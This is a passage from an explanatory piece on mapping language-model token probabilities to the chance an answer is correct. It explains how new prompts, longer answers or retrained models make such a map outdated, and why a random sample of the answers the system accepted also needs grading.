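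A new prompt can make this assumption false by changing the form of the answers. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on school maths when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first, because the most common answer was almost always right even when many samples disagreed with it. Answers can also be longer than any used to fit the map. The map in the example, fitted on answers of 20 and 200 tokens, would assign a 0.05% chance of being right to a 1,000-token answer with a geometric mean token probability of 0.90.

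A new model version can shift the scores without an obvious sign. In the Qwen3 experiment, further training raised average confidence from 0.88 to 0.98. If the geometric mean rose between the same two values, the old map would raise p for a 200-token answer from 0.56 to 0.73, even if accuracy had stayed the same.

Regular grading can detect such changes, but the system sends reviewers only its low-scoring answers. The developer therefore also needs to grade a random sample of the answers the system accepted, where an outdated map lets errors through.
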